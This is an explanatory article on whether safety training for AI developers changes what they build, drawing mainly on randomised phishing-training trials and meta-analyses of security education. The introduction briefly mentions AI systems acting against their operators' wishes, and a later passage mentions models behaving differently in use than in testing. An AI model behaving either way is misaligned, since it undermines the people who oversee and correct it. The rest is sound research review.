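# Does educating AI developers about safety risks change what they build?

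## What training is supposed to change, and how a change is measured

AI safety education teaches AI developers about the harm their systems can do and how to prevent it. "AI developer" covers anyone whose work shapes an AI system, including researchers, engineers and the product managers who decide what ships. The harms range from biased predictions and leaks of private data to systems that help criminals or act against the wishes of the people who run them. People often propose awareness campaigns, guides and courses as ways to make AI companies build more safely.

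Safety training for AI developers works if it changes the products they build. If a company trains its developers in January, its products should be different in some way by the following January. Its model might give dangerous advice less often, or a release might have been delayed two weeks because somebody ran a test that nobody used to run. A high score on the course quiz or a sincere promise to be careful doesn't show whether the product changed. Few researchers have followed AI developers from the course to the product. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where researchers have tested training on employees and programmers for about two decades.

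### From the lesson to the product

Training changes a product only if it changes how developers work. They have to pay attention to the lesson, learn what it teaches, care about the risk, intend to work differently and then do so, in that order. They also need the time and authority to finish the job, and the change has to remain in the finished product. Psychologists have long described persuasion as a similar sequence. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* summarizes William McGuire's version, in which a person must pass through twelve steps in order, from exposure to a message through understanding, agreement and memory to action and habit.

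The percentages below are invented to show how this affects the numbers. The example starts with 100 developers, and each percentage applies only to those who got through the row above.

| Link | Share who get through | Developers left |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to the lesson | 80% | 80 |
| Learn what it teaches | 50% | 40 |
| Care about the risk | 75% | 30 |
| Intend to work differently | 80% | 24 |
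| Act on the intention | 50% | 12 |
| Have the time and authority to finish | two thirds | 8 |
| See the change survive into the product | 50% | 4 |

Only four developers in 100 end up changing the product, even though no link in the chain loses more than half of the people who reach it. The Communication Initiative likens a campaign to a chain that cannot be stronger than its weakest link. Because the losses multiply, the whole chain is weaker than even that link. Perfect attendance would raise the final figure from four to five, while giving everyone who acts the time and authority to finish would raise it to six, which gives some idea of where effort would help most. The number of developers who change the product is only a rough guide to safety, because one developer who installs a safe default, a setting that gives the safe result unless someone deliberately changes it, may protect every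 user.

Studies have found losses at several of these links, including attention. Many employers use embedded training, in which they send staff fake phishing emails and immediately show a lesson to anyone who clicks. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a large study of one company's employees, found that people rarely read the lesson because they lacked time and saw little use in it. The training still had some effect, which the researchers attributed to the periodic reminder of the threat.

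Learning does not guarantee a change in behaviour. Bada, Sasse and Nurse (2019), in *Cyber Security Awareness Campaigns*, note that some people know the right answers to awareness questions but do not act on them. They argue that people must accept a message as relevant, understand how to respond, and be willing to do so "in the face of many other demands".

The step from intending to acting is the best measured. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, describe a pooled analysis of 47 experiments that had all strengthened people's intentions. On a scale where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one, intentions changed by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36. The gap was proportionally larger in 11 experiments on physical exercise, where intentions changed by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15. Intentions predict behaviour less well when the goal is difficult and, according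 to several studies, when it conflicts with other goals. Much of this research concerns diet, exercise and other personal habits, but developers may face the same problem, since meeting a release date will usually conflict with doing more safety work.

Teachers have little control over how much time or authority their students have at work. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) describes "shadow security", in which employees who cannot do their jobs within the official rules adopt their own workarounds, often despite knowing about the threat. Likewise, teaching an engineer why a launch should wait does not give them the authority to delay it.

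### Four things called education

The word "education" can refer to at least four activities. An awareness campaign draws attention to a risk through posters, newsletters, talks or messages on a login screen. A written guide or checklist sets out what to do, but developers must choose to open it. A course teaches knowledge or skills over a longer period. Secure-coding training, for example, teaches programmers to avoid, find and fix weaknesses in the software they write. An explicit instruction is a sentence in the task telling the developer that the result must be secure or safe.

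The boundaries between these activities are loose in practice. "Awareness training", the usual name for teaching general staff about risks and good habits, often means a short online module that is part campaign and part course. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) once insisted that "awareness is not training". Its current guidance, *Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program* (Merritt, Hansche and colleagues, 2024), puts everything under one umbrella term because government training managers used the old words inconsistently. A single term may suit administrators, but it is less helpful for judging evidence, since the four activities act on different links of the chain.

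A campaign works mainly on attention and does little about the remaining links. In *Cyber security awareness campaigns in the age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Bada and Nurse (2026) examined national campaigns from 2015 to 2025 in five world regions and found that they still relied on fear and large amounts of information, with inconsistent advice on what to do. A checklist has an advantage over a campaign because a developer can have it open when it is time to act.

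The effect of a course depends a lot on whether people receive facts or practise a skill. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) compared pooled results from many fields and found that programmes aimed at knowledge barely changed behaviour. On the same scale as before, educational approaches to climate change mitigation scored 0.09. Workplace training in skills such as interpersonal communication scored 0.62, and 0.94 where learners had to answer each small step correctly before moving on. Making the desired behaviour easier to carry out had the largest effect. None of these programmes taught AI developers, so the ranking does not predict how well a safety course would work, but it is a reason to ask what the course has people practise.

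Explicitly asking for safety skips the early links, because the person assigning the task already has the developer's attention and, by asking, grants some of the time and authority needed. But developers don't learn how to do the work from the instruction, so it can help only those who already know how or can find out.

### Knowledge, behaviour and product outcomes

Researchers can measure change at three points in the chain from training to product. A knowledge outcome is a change in what people know, believe or intend, usually measured with a quiz or questionnaire. A behaviour outcome is a change in what they do, such as whether they click a link or run a test. A product outcome is a change in what they build, such as fewer vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) in ordinary software or less biased predictions from an AI system. A large phishing trial in San Diego counted clicks,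 a behaviour outcome, while an experiment with AI engineers examined the predictions of the models they built, a product outcome.

Quizzes are easy to run, and researchers who study training measure knowledge and attitudes more often than behaviour. In *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, a post on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, researchers describe their pooled analysis of 69 studies. They count 48 that measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions and 33 that measured behaviour, some of which relied on participants' own reports.

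Merritt and colleagues recommend the Kirkpatrick model, which is common among professional trainers and has four levels: how learners react to the training, what they learn, whether their behaviour at work changes, and what results the organisation gets. They advise taking a baseline before the training and asking about behaviour three to six months afterwards. This advice is sound but limited, because much of the evidence they suggest is the impressions of learners, colleagues and managers. Those impressions may be accurate, but a log of a developer's tests, for example, is better evidence of more careful testing than the developer's own report.

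### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Merritt and colleagues give the example of staff who took 72 hours to deal with a known vulnerability before a training programme and 48 hours after it. The training may have caused the improvement, but a new tool, an extra hire or a stricter manager could also have done so. In the same guidance, they suggest combining training with other organisational changes for the greatest impact. This is sensible management, but it makes the effect of the training even harder to isolate.

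A control group deals with this problem by showing what would have happened without the training. It is made up of similar people who do not get the training. In a randomised trial, chance decides who goes into which group, so the keenest or most careful people do not collect in one of them. If the groups later differ by more than luck would explain, the difference can be attributed to the training. Prümmer and colleagues systematically reviewed 142 papers on security training and found that most evaluations were not experiments. The most common design simply tested people before and after the training, and samples were often small. Most of the studies reported benefits, whatever the topic or teaching method, but so few had a control group that these results are weaker evidence than they seem.

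Evidence that people who know more behave better does not show that training changes behaviour. Albarracín and colleagues cite research that found a correlation of 0.29 between financial knowledge and financial behaviour, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. When researchers measured the knowledge first and the behaviour afterwards, the correlation fell to 0.09. People may learn about money because they already manage it, and developers may likewise take a safety course because they already care about safety.

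Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company randomly assigns 100 developers to take a course and another 100 to take none. Three months later, 30 of the trained developers run a safety test before release, compared with 20 of the others. The difference is 10 percentage points, or a relative increase of 50%, because 10 is half of 20. Both figures are correct, but the relative one can make a small change look large, as when a fall in errors from 2% to 1%, a single percentage point, is described as a halving.

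Many studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of a behaviour are the number of people who do it divided by the number who do not, here 30/70 for the trained group and 20/80 for the control group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.71, where 1 would mean no difference. The trained developers are only 1.5 times as likely to run the test, however, not 1.71 times. Albarracín and colleagues loosely describe an odds ratio of 2 as "twice as likely". That is nearly true for rare behaviour, where it lifts a rate of 3% to about 6%, but misleading for common behaviour, where it lifts a rate of 30% only to about 46%.

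For scores, the usual measure is the effect size *d*, the scale behind the figures for intentions and behaviour above:

*d* = (average of the trained group − average of the control group) ÷ spread of individual scores

The spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a person's score from the average. If trained developers average 70 on a quiz, untrained ones average 60 and the spread is 20, then *d* is 10/20, or 0.5. With bell-shaped scores, the average trained developer would score higher than about 69% of untrained developers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but researchers do not apply these labels consistently. *Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors*, an analysis of behaviour-change programmes, converts an overall odds ratio of 1.70 into a *d* of 0.29 and calls it medium, though it would be small by Albarracín and colleagues' table.

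Every such figure is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how far off it might be. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. For the invented trial, the interval around the 10-point difference runs from about −2 to 22 points. That range includes zero, so the course may have had no effect. With 2,000 developers and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 6 to 14 points.

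Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, pooled 69 studies. They found an effect size (*d*) of 1.02 for knowledge and attitudes, with an interval from 0.58 to 1.46, and 0.36 for behaviour, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.80. They concluded that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour. But the behaviour interval includes both no effect and a large one, so it supports only the weaker conclusion that the effect is uncertain.

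### Why computer security is the nearest comparison

Security resembles AI safety in ways that matter for training. A flaw may stay invisible in ordinary use, it usually harms someone other than the person who made it, and preventing it competes with features and deadlines. Employers have responded with courses, campaigns and guides, and researchers have had years to test them.

Most security training trials teach people who use email and don't build anything. These trials can test whether a lesson changes what people click on, but they have no product to examine. Experiments with programmers are therefore a closer match for AI developers.

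Security problems also often have a known fix. For example, a programmer who puts a visitor's text directly into a database command creates a well-understood vulnerability, but a standard technique removes it, and a reviewer can check that it is gone. Some AI safety work is similar, such as comparing a model's error rates across groups of people. But a developer can know that a model may behave differently in use than it did in testing, care about the problem, and still have no reliable way to fix it. For risks like this, results from security training probably overstate how much training would help.

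## Randomised trials of security awareness training with employees

Phishing emails trick people into following a harmful link or giving away a password. Employers can send harmless imitations and record who clicks, so researchers can test phishing training on thousands of people during their ordinary work. In four trials since 2019, each with more than 10,000 employees, training changed the number of clicks by less than three per 100 emails. In one of these trials, training led to more clicks.

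### The San Diego trial

The most detailed of the four trials took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, followed 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses, and finance and IT staff, for eight months. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month, and the trial used ten different emails in all.

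The trial randomly assigned every employee to one of five groups of about 3,950 people. In the control group, anyone who clicked a link in a simulated phishing email saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, the click opened a lesson. Two lessons were static pages of advice, and two were interactive exercises with questions. One lesson of each kind gave general tips, while the other pointed out the warning signs in the email the employee had just fallen for.

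The trained groups clicked slightly less often. Averaged over the ten emails, just under 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with just over 12.0% of the trained groups. The difference is 1.7 percentage points, or 17 fewer people clicking for every 1,000 sent one such email. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* gives the difference as 2%, and heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent* gives the more exact figure.

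After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier clicks, Ho and colleagues found that the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower in the trained groups (odds ratio 0.905, 95% interval 0.863 to 0.950). The interval excludes 1, so the effect is probably real. Applied to the control group's click rate, that odds ratio implies about 11 fewer clicks per 1,000 people, rather than 17. With either figure, well over 100 of every 1,000 people would still click.

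The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Many employees who avoided the early emails clicked on a later one. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

The 17 clicks measure the effect of running the programme, which is what an employer needs to know, rather than the effect of reading a lesson. Employees saw a lesson only if they clicked, so for most of the trial most people in the trained groups had not seen one.

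UC San Diego Health also requires all staff to take a yearly online course, with videos and quizzes largely about phishing and similar tricks. Because everybody has to take it, Ho and colleagues had no untrained group. Earlier studies had found that quiz scores rise after such courses and fall back within months, so Ho and colleagues reasoned that if the course helped, people who had just finished it should click less than people who had taken it long ago. They found no significant link between clicking and time since the course: employees who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had gone more than a year without it.

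This is weaker evidence than the trial of embedded lessons. The timing of employees' training was not randomised, and comparing recent with older training would miss a benefit that lasted for years.

### Few people read the lesson

More than half of the training sessions in San Diego ended within 10 seconds. The timer recorded no time for between 37% and 51% of sessions, depending on the format, although script-blocking software may have stopped it from recording some visits. Employees completed about 24% of the lessons. They completed their first lesson about as rarely as later ones, so boredom with repeated training does not seem to explain the low completion rate.

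Employees have other things to do, and most of them close the training page. Ho and colleagues think this helps to explain why training looks better in laboratories. In one laboratory study, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material.

An earlier trial had the same problem. In *Going Spear Phishing*, Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014) sent three simulated phishing emails to 1,359 employees to test embedded training, in which a lesson appears as soon as someone clicks on the link. They found no significant benefit. Many participants did not read the lesson, and people tended to click on all three emails or none. According to Vanderbilt University, whose business school dean was one of the researchers, some employees told the help desk that they had closed the lesson page because they feared it was part of the attack.

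One result from San Diego suggests that training might work if people completed it. Among employees assigned to interactive lessons, those who had completed at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had not. However, completion was not randomised, so the difference may reflect self-selection. Employees were free to close the page, and those who chose to finish may have been more careful or less busy than their colleagues and might have clicked less anyway.

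Ho and colleagues considered this explanation and offered some evidence against it, but left the question open. If careful people both finish lessons and avoid phishing, people who completed the static lessons should also have done better, but they did not. This argument has some force, but interactive lessons took more effort to complete. Employees had to answer every question, whereas in a static lesson they only had to click a button at the end of the page. Those who completed the interactive lessons may therefore have been unusually conscientious.

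A better test would make everybody do the exercises. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, came close to this in a trial with 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. The training was compulsory. One group of about 6,000 watched videos and took a quiz, and another of about 6,000 did the same and then practised on sample emails. Each employee received one fake phishing email within the next three months.

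The people who had done the exercises clicked 10.4% of the time, compared with 10.6% for those who had only watched the videos. If interactive practice cut the odds of clicking by 19%, the exercise group's rate should have been below 9%, and chance is unlikely to have hidden such a difference in groups this large. The exercises differed from those in San Diego and were not given in response to a mistake, but the result still makes self-selection a more likely explanation for the 19%.

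Rozema and Davis also had a control group, but it included only 462 people because the firm needed most staff to complete their yearly training on time. The control group clicked 9.8% of the time, slightly less than the trained employees. Because the group was so small, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 2 percentage points fewer clicks after training to 3.5 points more. An effect as large as the one in San Diego is well within that range. The trial gives no evidence that training reduced clicking, but its data are too imprecise to justify the certainty of its title.

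The click rate was again clearly higher for hard fake emails (15.0%) than for easy ones (7.0%). Training seemed to reduce clicks on the hard emails and increase them on the easy ones. This may be worth following up, but the comparison splits an untrained group of only 462 people into three.

### When training made things worse

*Phishing in Organizations*, by Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022) of ETH Zurich, reports the longest of the large trials. Over 15 months, a company working with the researchers sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half the employees were in the training group. If they fell for an email, for example by entering a password, they saw a page that explained the mistake and offered a video and quizzes. The other half saw no lesson.

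The training group and the control group each received about 59,000 emails. The training group clicked 3,593 times and the control group 3,087 times, a difference of roughly nine clicks per 1,000 emails. The training group also took dangerous steps, such as entering a password, more often (2,730 times, compared with 2,155). The company had assigned people to the groups at random, so the training probably caused the difference.

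It is less clear why a lesson would do harm. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 1,000 employees and received 151 complete answers. Among those who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. It is plausible that some thought the page had blocked a real attack, but a small voluntary survey cannot establish this.

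The same trial tested warnings placed above the fake emails, which worked much better. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who saw a short warning and 1,289 for those who saw a detailed one. Unlike the lesson, a warning reaches people before they make the mistake and does not require them to remember anything. However, the measured effect may be larger than the true effect, because the company put these warnings only on its own simulated emails and some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

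In a later trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain and other researchers tried to separate the effect of a lesson's content from the effect of the reminder that comes with it. They assigned 4,554 employees of a large Swiss company to nine groups and sent them three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. One group saw a lesson after entering their login details on a fake website. Another saw no lesson but received an email the next morning warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group received neither and never learned that they had failed a test.

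The results below cover only employees who fell for at least one of the emails.

| Group | Clicked on two emails | Clicked on all three | Entered details twice | Entered details all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 37.0% | 15.0% | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson | 33.1% | 12.6% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 26.5% | 6.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning email was significantly better than the lesson at preventing clicks. The two were about equally good at stopping people from entering their details, and both did better than the control group. The most striking gap is in the last column, but it involves very few people: ten in the control group, one in the lesson group and two in the warning group.

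The researchers credit the reminder, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the content of the lesson added no measurable effect. The warning email was a threat as well as a reminder, and it also went to the employee's manager. The researchers acknowledge that they never tested a reminder by itself.

Other changes to the training did not help much either. A lesson the next morning worked about as well as an immediate one. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice made no significant difference, and neither did the promise of a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email. In interviews, some employees who had fallen for all three emails showed that they knew the usual warning signs. They blamed work pressure and the amount of email they received. The interviews covered only 25 volunteers, but their accounts fit the trial's results.

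It is unclear why a lesson helped a little in this trial but did harm in the earlier one. The researchers note that the emails in the earlier trial were sent further apart. A reminder may keep people alert for two weeks but have no effect two months later.

### The case for immediate feedback

In the most favourable of the large trials, Bender, Horn and colleagues (2024, *Phishing feedback*) sent two simulated phishing emails, two weeks apart, to about 11,000 employees of a US health company. They randomly assigned employees to receive either brief feedback on how they had handled the first email or no feedback. In the feedback group, people who clicked were immediately taken to a page that told them the email was a test and how to avoid the next one. People who ignored the email received a message a week later congratulating them and asking them to report suspicious emails in future.

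Among people who had clicked on the first email, 50% of the control group fell for the second, compared with 40% of those who had received feedback. Among people who had ignored the first email, the figures were 22% and 20%. Feedback also raised the share of these people who reported the second email, from 7% to 10%. All three differences were statistically significant.

The fall of 10 percentage points applies only to employees who had already clicked, while San Diego's 1.7 points covers all employees, so the two can't be compared directly. Out of 1,000 employees in this trial, about 89 would click on the first email, and feedback would stop about nine of them from falling for the second. About 800 would ignore the first email, and feedback would stop about 16 of them from falling for the second. That makes roughly 25 fewer clicks per 1,000 employees, which is fairly close to San Diego's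 17.

Most of the benefit therefore came from people who had made no mistake and had only received a friendly email about reporting. This is more evidence that being reminded of phishing matters at least as much as being taught about it. Bender and colleagues could not tell whether the feedback worked through knowledge, fear of punishment or something else. They tracked responses to only one further email, and they note that employees may have been more careful because they knew they were being tested.

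The next table puts the four large trials on the same scale, using the click rates or counts in each paper.

| Trial | Training | Change in clicks per 1,000 emails | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues | Feedback after one simulated email | About 25 fewer | Yes |
| Ho and colleagues | Lesson after each click | About 17 fewer | Yes |
| Rozema and Davis | Compulsory course beforehand | About 7 more | No |
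| Lain and colleagues | Voluntary lesson after falling for an email | About 9 more | Yes |

Punishment can have a larger effect. Bender and colleagues describe an experiment at a manufacturing company in which employees who fell for a test were visited by the security team, temporarily lost access to the company network and had to explain themselves in writing. Few employers would want to treat their staff this way, but it cut these employees' failure rate on the next test by 25 percentage points. They still failed about twice as often as colleagues who had passed the first test.

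### Why falling click rates can mislead

Some of the best-known evidence for phishing training comes from studies that compared employees with their own earlier results. Kumaraguru and Sheng (2008), in *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training*, tested an embedded training system called PhishGuru at a Portuguese company and concluded that its success in the laboratory carried over to the workplace. Slides from the team's CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory report a significant difference between the day of the training and two days later, and no significant change after seven days. The University of Waterloo's *Phishing Study Design Handout* lists an untrained group among the study's conditions, but the results in the slides are comparisons between days, and Ho and colleagues criticise the study for not measuring the improvement against a true control group.

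They make the same criticism of a 2023 study by Hillman, Harel and Toch, who sent three simulated emails to about 5,000 employees of an Israeli institution. A summary on a Tel Aviv University website lists "Simulated emails work" as the study's first finding. It also says the timing and content of the training made no significant difference to clicking, which agrees with the later Swiss trial.

Without a control group, a difference between the test emails can be mistaken for an effect of training. In San Diego, 31.0% of the control group clicked on the vacation email and 3.4% on one about a compromised login. An employer who sent those two emails in that order would see clicks fall sharply without any training. If the order were reversed, even excellent training would appear to make employees more likely to click.

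People who click once are also likely to do better next time without any help, because some of them were only tired or in a hurry. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In the trial by Bender and colleagues, 50% of the people who clicked on the first email and received no feedback did not fall for the second, compared with 60% of those who received feedback. If the company had given everybody feedback, it might have credited the feedback with the full 60%. The control group shows that about 50% would have improved anyway, so the feedback accounts for about ten percentage points.

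Bender and colleagues give two more examples. At a US healthcare institution, employees who often clicked on simulated phishing emails had to take a training course. Their click rate fell over a series of 20 emails, but so did everybody else's, and there was no evidence that the course sped up the decline. In a study of more than 25,000 users of a university email system, those who fell for a fake email received a warning, and fewer people fell for a second one. But fewer people were reading their email by then, so the researchers could not tell whether the warning had worked.

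Comparing trained and untrained employees can mislead if the groups were not assigned at random. Embedded training gives a lesson only to employees who click on a simulated phishing email, and they are more likely than their colleagues to click again. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 simulated campaigns that a US university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one email, and had therefore seen a lesson, clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked. This difference does not show that the lesson doubled the risk, because employees who click once are more likely to click again anyway.

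Hydari and colleagues used statistical adjustments to estimate how much of the gap came from lasting differences between people, such as their jobs and habits. They concluded that these differences explain most repeat clicking. By their estimate, clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This could mean the lessons did harm, as in the trial by Lain and colleagues. But everybody who clicked saw a lesson, so the data cannot separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click. Some designs, including pages that encouraged people to report suspicious emails, seemed to avoid the problem, and a randomised trial could test whether they do.

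In *Beyond the Click*, Dawkins and Haney (2026) call the value of simulated phishing "hotly-debated" and present the views of three experts on why many programmes fail and the need for more meaningful measures of success.

### From email users to product designers

Deciding whether to click on an email takes a moment, often in the middle of other work. Designing a product takes weeks or months, and colleagues may review a decision before it reaches a customer. If training fails with email users mainly because they aren't paying attention, it might work better with designers, who have more time to apply what they know. But an employee gives up very little by ignoring a suspicious email, while a designer may have to drop features or miss a deadline to make a product safer. The trials did not test whether people follow their training when they have to give up that much.

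The lessons were also short, and much of the advice was familiar. In San Diego, even the control group had to take the yearly security course, so the trial measured the effect of adding brief lessons to existing training. It provides little evidence about courses that teach engineers an unfamiliar skill, such as how to test a model for biased predictions. Ho and colleagues accept that very different methods, such as live teaching by an instructor who can correct individual misunderstandings, might produce much better results.

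Most participants were not engineers. Lain and colleagues studied a workforce that included shop staff and logistics workers, and they say it is unclear whether their results apply to software engineering companies. The San Diego and financial technology trials included technical staff but did not report results for them separately.

Small changes in individual behaviour may also matter more in product design than they do for phishing clicks. An attacker may need only one employee to click, so a company with 120 clicks is hardly safer than one with 138. But one employee who reports a phishing email can protect everybody else. Lain and colleagues estimated that if 100 people at a company received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. The security team could then block the email for the whole company. Similarly,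 a course that changed the behaviour of only two engineers in 100 could be worthwhile if one of them caught a serious flaw before release, but phishing trials cannot show whether a course would change even that many.

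## Pooled results and follow-up studies: how large the effect is and how long it lasts

The large phishing trials tested whether a few kinds of lesson reduced one kind of mistake. Researchers use meta-analysis to judge security training more broadly. They convert the results of many studies to a common scale, usually the effect size *d*, and average them, normally giving more weight to the more precise studies. Averaging can reveal an effect that each study was too small to detect, but it doesn't remove any bias the studies share.

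### The Leiden meta-analysis

In 2024, Prümmer and colleagues at Leiden University published a meta-analysis of security training in general, the first they knew of. They searched again in August 2023 with the search terms from their earlier review of 142 papers, and found 69 eligible studies. They grouped the studies by outcome and by design, separating those that compared different groups of people from those that tested the same people more than once.

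| Outcome | Effect size (*d*) | 95% interval | Chance that a trained person outscores an untrained one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 70% |
| Knowledge, attitudes and intentions | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 | 76% |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 | 60% |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen trained person scores higher than a randomly chosen untrained person. If training made no difference, this would be 50%. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance equals the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*/√2. For behaviour, *d* is 0.36, so *d*/√2 is about 0.25, and 60% of the curve lies below that point. The interval for behaviour runs from 47%, slightly worse than no training, to 71%.

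According to the team's post on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, the behaviour figure comes only from studies that compared separate groups. It may therefore be based on fewer than the 33 studies that measured behaviour, which would help explain the wide interval.

### Whether training is unable to change behaviour

Prümmer and colleagues concluded that training clearly cannot change behaviour, but their interval is too wide to show that. The San Diego phishing trial's odds ratio converts to a *d* of about 0.06, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.08, less than a tenth as wide as theirs. The trial is good evidence that one kind of lesson has a very small effect, but not that all training does.

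The evidence that training changes knowledge more than behaviour is only slightly stronger. The two averages differ by 0.66, with an interval of about 0.03 to 1.3, assuming the two sets of results are independent. The gap is probably real, but it could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

Prümmer and colleagues also suggest that future researchers could use these averages as the smallest effects worth looking for. For behaviour, this seems like bad advice. A trial needs only about 120 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.36, but about 5,000 to detect one as small as San Diego's. Trials planned this way would usually miss small effects, which can be worth having if the training is cheap or the mistake is serious.

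### Why the averages may be wrong

Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that does not. Suppose a course has a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and many teams each test it on 30 trained and 30 untrained people. Their estimates will vary widely by chance, and a benefit will be statistically significant only if it is above about 0.5. If only the teams that find a significant benefit publish, the average effect in a meta-analysis of their papers will be more than five times the true effect.

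Security training research is vulnerable to this problem because many of its studies are small. In their earlier systematic review, Prümmer and colleagues also found that researchers tested many programmes on people other than employees. The reviewers did not rate each study's risk of bias, because they knew of no tool that suited such varied designs.

Poor reporting can have a similar effect. Baki and Verma (2021), in *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, reviewed 82 studies of who falls for phishing and what helps. They had to leave 45 out of their meta-analysis because the papers lacked necessary figures, such as group sizes. Across the remaining studies, training significantly improved people's ability to detect phishing. But a team that finds no effect may be more likely to write "no significant difference" and leave out the details, in which case the missing results would be weaker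 than those included.

Self-reports in some of the Leiden behaviour studies probably inflate the average further, because people who have just finished a course on passwords know which answers its designers want. Studies that test the same people before and after training have a different weakness, since people may do better the second time just from practice.

The choice of measure may also make behaviour look harder to change than it is. A 20-question quiz measures knowledge fairly precisely, but a person's response to a single fake email depends a lot on luck, such as whether they are expecting a parcel. Luck widens the spread of individual scores, so the same real improvement produces a smaller *d*. Differences in measurement may therefore explain some of the gap between 1.02 and 0.36.

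### What other reviews found

In *How effective are social engineering interventions?*, Bullee and Junger (2020) used a stricter standard, including only experiments that tested a way of making people less vulnerable to social engineering. Social engineering is the use of deception to get people to give away information or access, and phishing is its best-known form. They found 19 such experiments, with 37 separate results and 23,146 participants.

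Some interventions worked very well and others had no effect. Intensive interventions worked better than light ones, and narrowly focused ones worked better than broad ones. This could explain why ten seconds on a web page achieves so little. But Bullee and Junger were comparing results across studies, which may have differed in other ways. For example, researchers can more easily give intensive training to a few dozen volunteers than to a whole company, and volunteers may pay more attention.

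The Leiden team found little evidence of similar patterns. Games and presentations had larger effects than group discussions, but the differences between methods were not statistically significant. Effects also did not differ significantly by whether people trained online or in person, alone or in a group, or with one method or several. These results do not contradict Bullee and Junger, because how a course is taught is separate from how intensive or narrow it is.

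*Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, a student thesis at the University of Twente, pooled experiments from 2015 to 2021 and found an average effect of 0.50. That is between the Leiden figures for behaviour and knowledge, as one might expect from a mix of interventions and tests.

In *Do SETA Interventions Change Security Behavior?*, Nwachukwu, Vidgren and colleagues (2023) reviewed 21 studies of security education, training and awareness (SETA) from nine leading journals, without pooling the results. The studies drew on 23 different theories, but the reviewers concluded that knowledge of how to design effective training was still mostly anecdotal. Selecting only leading journals probably improved the quality of the studies reviewed, but it could worsen publication bias if those journals are more likely to publish striking results.

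In one experiment in the review, Wright and Marett gave each of their students a "super-secure code" in a sealed envelope and taught them about phishing and hacking in class. They then sent the students a phishing email that asked for the code, and 32% gave it away. The lessons may have helped, since more students might have given it away without them, but the result shows that people can still make the mistake after teachers have worked hard to prevent it.

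### How quickly people forget

Most follow-up studies have tested whether people can still tell phishing emails from real ones some months after training. *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) did this at a German land survey office, where all staff had to attend a three- to four-hour tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security. Volunteers then judged 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing. Different employees took the test each time it was given, so nobody improved by seeing the same emails again.

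The score in the table below rises when people catch more phishing emails without rejecting more real ones, and a score of 0 means they did no better than guessing. The score is different from the effect size *d*.

| Time of test | People tested | Average score | Share of the initial gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | – |
| Immediately after | 35 | 2.13 | 100% |
| 4 months | 34 | 1.60 | 48% |
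| 6 months | 37 | 1.45 | 33% |
| 8 months | 54 | 1.39 | 27% |
| 12 months | 36 | 1.55 | 43% |

Six months after the tutorial, a third of the initial gain remained, but the groups were so small that the interval around that estimate runs from slightly below zero to about three quarters of the initial gain. Reinheimer and colleagues concluded that the effect had worn off by then, because scores from six months on were not significantly better than before the tutorial. The scores at four and six months differ by only 0.15, which could easily be chance. The simplest reading of the table is that employees lost about half of the gain within four months and then forgot much more slowly. The rise at 12 months is probably chance too.

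Memory often fades in this way. *Knowledge Expiration in Security Awareness Training* (Zhang, 2018) describes the "forgetting curve" that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed in 1885 after memorising nonsense syllables and testing himself for up to 31 days. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens.

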